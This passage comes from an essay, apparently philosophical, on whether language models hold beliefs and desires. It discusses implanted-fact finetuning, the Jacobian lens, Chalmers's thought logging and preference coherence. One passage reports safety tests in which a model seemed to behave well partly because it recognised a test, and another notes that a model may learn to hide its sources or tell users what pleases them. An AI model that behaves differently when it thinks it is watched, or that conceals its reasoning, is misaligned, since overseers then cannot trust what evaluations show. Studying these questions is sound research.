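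This measure is stricter than the ordinary idea of belief in one respect. If Ana says that she expects rain because the forecast predicted it, naming her source doesn't mean she lacks the belief. The measure is better suited to testing whether a model treats a claim as part of its general knowledge. The results on that question were mixed, because the model gave up its claims under pressure more often than models that had been finetuned separately for each claim.

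Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for relying on the claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the rate further on several tests, but they point out that the model may just have learned not to mention the tag. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. They had to examine its activations to look for hidden disbelief.

### Words that a model is ready to use

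They used a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. It works as follows:

1. For an activation h at a certain layer, calculate how a tiny change in h would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones.
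2. Average these effects over 1,000 texts, to separate the model's general tendencies from the peculiarities of any one text. The result is a table of numbers, J.
3. Multiply a new activation by J, then convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, just as the model does with its final activations.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. Neither word was in the request or the answer. The model seems to reason with the activations that the lens reveals. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

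In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, as if the model had recognised that the situation was a test. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This would be expected if the model had behaved well partly because it took the situation to be a test. But removing the representations may have other effects, so the change in behaviour alone does not prove that explanation.

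In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. After this training, the model also behaved better in conversations where nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the lens. Removing the representations behind those words largely undid the improvement. This is evidence that some of the same representations affect both what the model says about itself and how it otherwise behaves. Stich thought psychologists might not find such a link in people.

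Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" while their model processed false claims. These words were prominent in the original model, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. This counts against the suspicion that the trained model was privately rejecting what it said. However, they had fitted the lens to the original model, so it might have missed signs of disbelief that training had moved elsewhere. A model could also fail to mark a claim as false without believing it, just as a person can daydream about winning a prize without believing or rejecting the idea.

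### Chalmers's thought log

The basic form of the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. If it shows "fake", someone still has to work out what the model represents as fake. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding concepts is not enough. If the concepts KILL and HUMANS are active, the model may represent *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if researchers know the whole proposition, they still need to know the model's attitude towards it. Ana's assistant might represent that she misses her train because it expects this, because it is aiming for it, or because it is supposing it to make a backup plan.

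Chalmers calls his programme *propositional interpretability*. Its central challenge is to build a system for *thought logging*, which records a machine's most relevant attitudes over time. For the travel assistant, the log might include a belief that the train leaves at nine, a goal of getting Ana on board and, a moment later, a supposition that the traffic is bad. Chalmers suggests that activations encode a model's currently active attitudes and weights encode its standing ones. If so, a log of activations alone would leave out most of what the model believes.

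Chalmers allows for *generalised* attitudes, which need not be mental states or have contents structured like sentences. A thermostat may represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70, whether or not it has a mind. His programme can therefore proceed without first settling whether machines have minds. Generalised attitudes resemble Schwitzgebel's belief\*, but Chalmers wants to find them in a system's mechanisms and not only in its behaviour. He traces the programme to Lewis, who asked how someone could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him.

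One obstacle is finding out how a model combines concepts. If Ana's file mentions a train at nine and a bus at ten, the model has to match each time to the right vehicle. Millière and Buckner describe research that makes some progress on this, finding that language models attach matching "binding ID" patterns to a thing and its attributes. Identifying attitudes is harder, and Chalmers notes that researchers have done little work on any besides belief and knowledge.

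Degrees of belief are also hard to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, think that three methods of measuring them are unreliable. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, its answer depends partly on chance, because models choose words at random from the likely ones. If they ask the same question many times and count the answers, the result depends on how much randomness the user has allowed. The third method is to use the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. After "The train leaves at", for example, a model might give "9:00" a probability of 0.5 and "nine" a probability of 0.3. Both express the same proposition, and the numbers partly reflect how people usually write times, so even their sum, 0.8, need not be the model's confidence that the train leaves at nine.

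Schwitzgebel's problem of tacit belief also applies to thought logs, because nobody could list everything the assistant believes about even one train. Chalmers asks that a log include only the most relevant attitudes, but which ones are relevant depends on what someone wants to explain. Different logs might then describe the same activations equally well, and an interpretationist could accept this more easily than Fodor could.

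### Preferences and goals

There is less evidence about desires. One approach is to offer a model many choices and see whether they fit a set of *utilities*, numbers that are higher for the options it prefers. Suppose that the assistant would choose the train over the bus, the bus over a taxi, and a taxi over the train. No utilities could fit these choices, because they would have to satisfy:

u(train) > u(bus) > u(taxi) > u(train)

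In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues reported that the choices of language models fit increasingly coherent utilities. On an interpretationist view, a coherent pattern of choices is some reason to attribute desires. But a model's choices may change with the wording of the question. For example, a model might choose the train when a user asks which option is best, but the bus when she asks which she should take. If so, the utilities would describe how the model responds to wording rather than what it wants for her.

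Even if the assistant's stated preferences are stable, they might not guide its actions. It might always say it prefers trains but book a bus whenever the bus company's website is easier to use. A model trained on the writing of people with fairly coherent preferences might also reproduce that coherence without caring about the outcome. For desires, the standard of use would require that changing the supposed preference changes what the assistant plans and does.

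Some philosophers think that ordinary conversation already justifies attributing attitudes to models. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models plainly answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald give the more specific reason that models can make a picture out of typed characters and introduce new names for its parts. These names cannot get their reference from the training data, so the model's intention to refer may best explain how they refer. Both arguments, which Millière and Buckner discuss, depend on how literally we should take these descriptions. Someone who denies that a model has intentions can also deny that it "answers" in the sense that requires them.

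Patrick Butlin distinguishes agency from desire. On his view, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it to reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also reason from its goals and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Many systems built on language models are arguably agents, but most have goals that their designers chose, so they do not meet his conditions for desire. The origin of a goal probably does not matter so much, since Ana's desire to stay dry may be largely innate and would still be her desire.

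### Goldstein and Levinstein's split verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein reach one conclusion about representation and another about action. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, because the models meet the main conditions set by naturalistic theories of representation. The models' activations carry information, affect their output, support reasoning, often mirror the structure of their subject matter, and result from a process of selection in training. A study they cite found that the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If so, the model's processing of "it will rain" and "va a llover" has something in common, as one would expect if both sentences express the same proposition.

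Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. They cite a 2024 study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more after it had played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest that models can plan around other agents. But it could equally be a sign that earlier text influences later choices, which is the instability that worries them.

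Newer agents provide better evidence. Programs that write software can divide a task into parts, make a plan, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is an error in one file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein still see three complications:

- The goals come from the user's instructions.
- Each session starts afresh, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up.
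- Training, instructions and the user's requests all influence the agent, without any clear order of priority among its goals.

The first two complications are not decisive. People often adopt goals because an employer asks them to, and a man who forgets each day's events can still have beliefs during the day. Agents with memory files, like Ana's assistant, also carry some information from one session to the next. The third is more serious, because if a slight change of wording makes the assistant abandon its goal, attributing the goal to it is of very little use in predicting its behaviour. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task in many different wordings and putting different obstacles in its way.

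### The model and the character

Ana's assistant, a chess opponent and a fictional pirate may all run on the same model. If the pirate declares that the earth is flat, it is unclear whether anything believes it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent. An agent that plays chess with Ana would want to win and have no interest in poetry, even if the same model wrote her a poem the day before. This would explain much of the instability in the model's behaviour, since different agents can want different things. But the proposal helps only if behaviour is stable within a session. Someone who counts a new agent after every inconsistency could never find an unstable agent.

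The opposite suggestion is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the model's behaviour in all the sessions. The model would then sometimes produce statements it does not believe. This suggestion also needs independent evidence, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. A reliable way to detect when a model's internal states contradict its statements would provide some of that evidence.

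Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that makes it a helpful assistant. After training, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. When the trained model played a character other than Claude, words marking its responses as fictional appeared in the lens. The assistant's point of view therefore seems to affect the model's processing even when the model speaks as somebody else, just as an actor's own view of the world still affects him when he plays Hamlet. This makes the assistant more than one role among many, even though training produced it.

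The experiments with implanted facts suggest how to tell whether a belief belongs to the model or only to a character. If the pirate's instructions contain a false claim about the tides, researchers can end the role-play and see whether the model still relies on the claim when it plans a boat trip. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted claims often disappeared when challenged, as we might expect if they belonged to a role, while finetuned claims generally survived. On this test, general knowledge such as the capital of France is the best candidate for something the model itself believes, because many characters can draw on it. But the goal of catching the nine o'clock train exists only while the instructions and the memory file keep it in place, so if anything wants Ana to catch her train, it is the assistant and not the underlying model.
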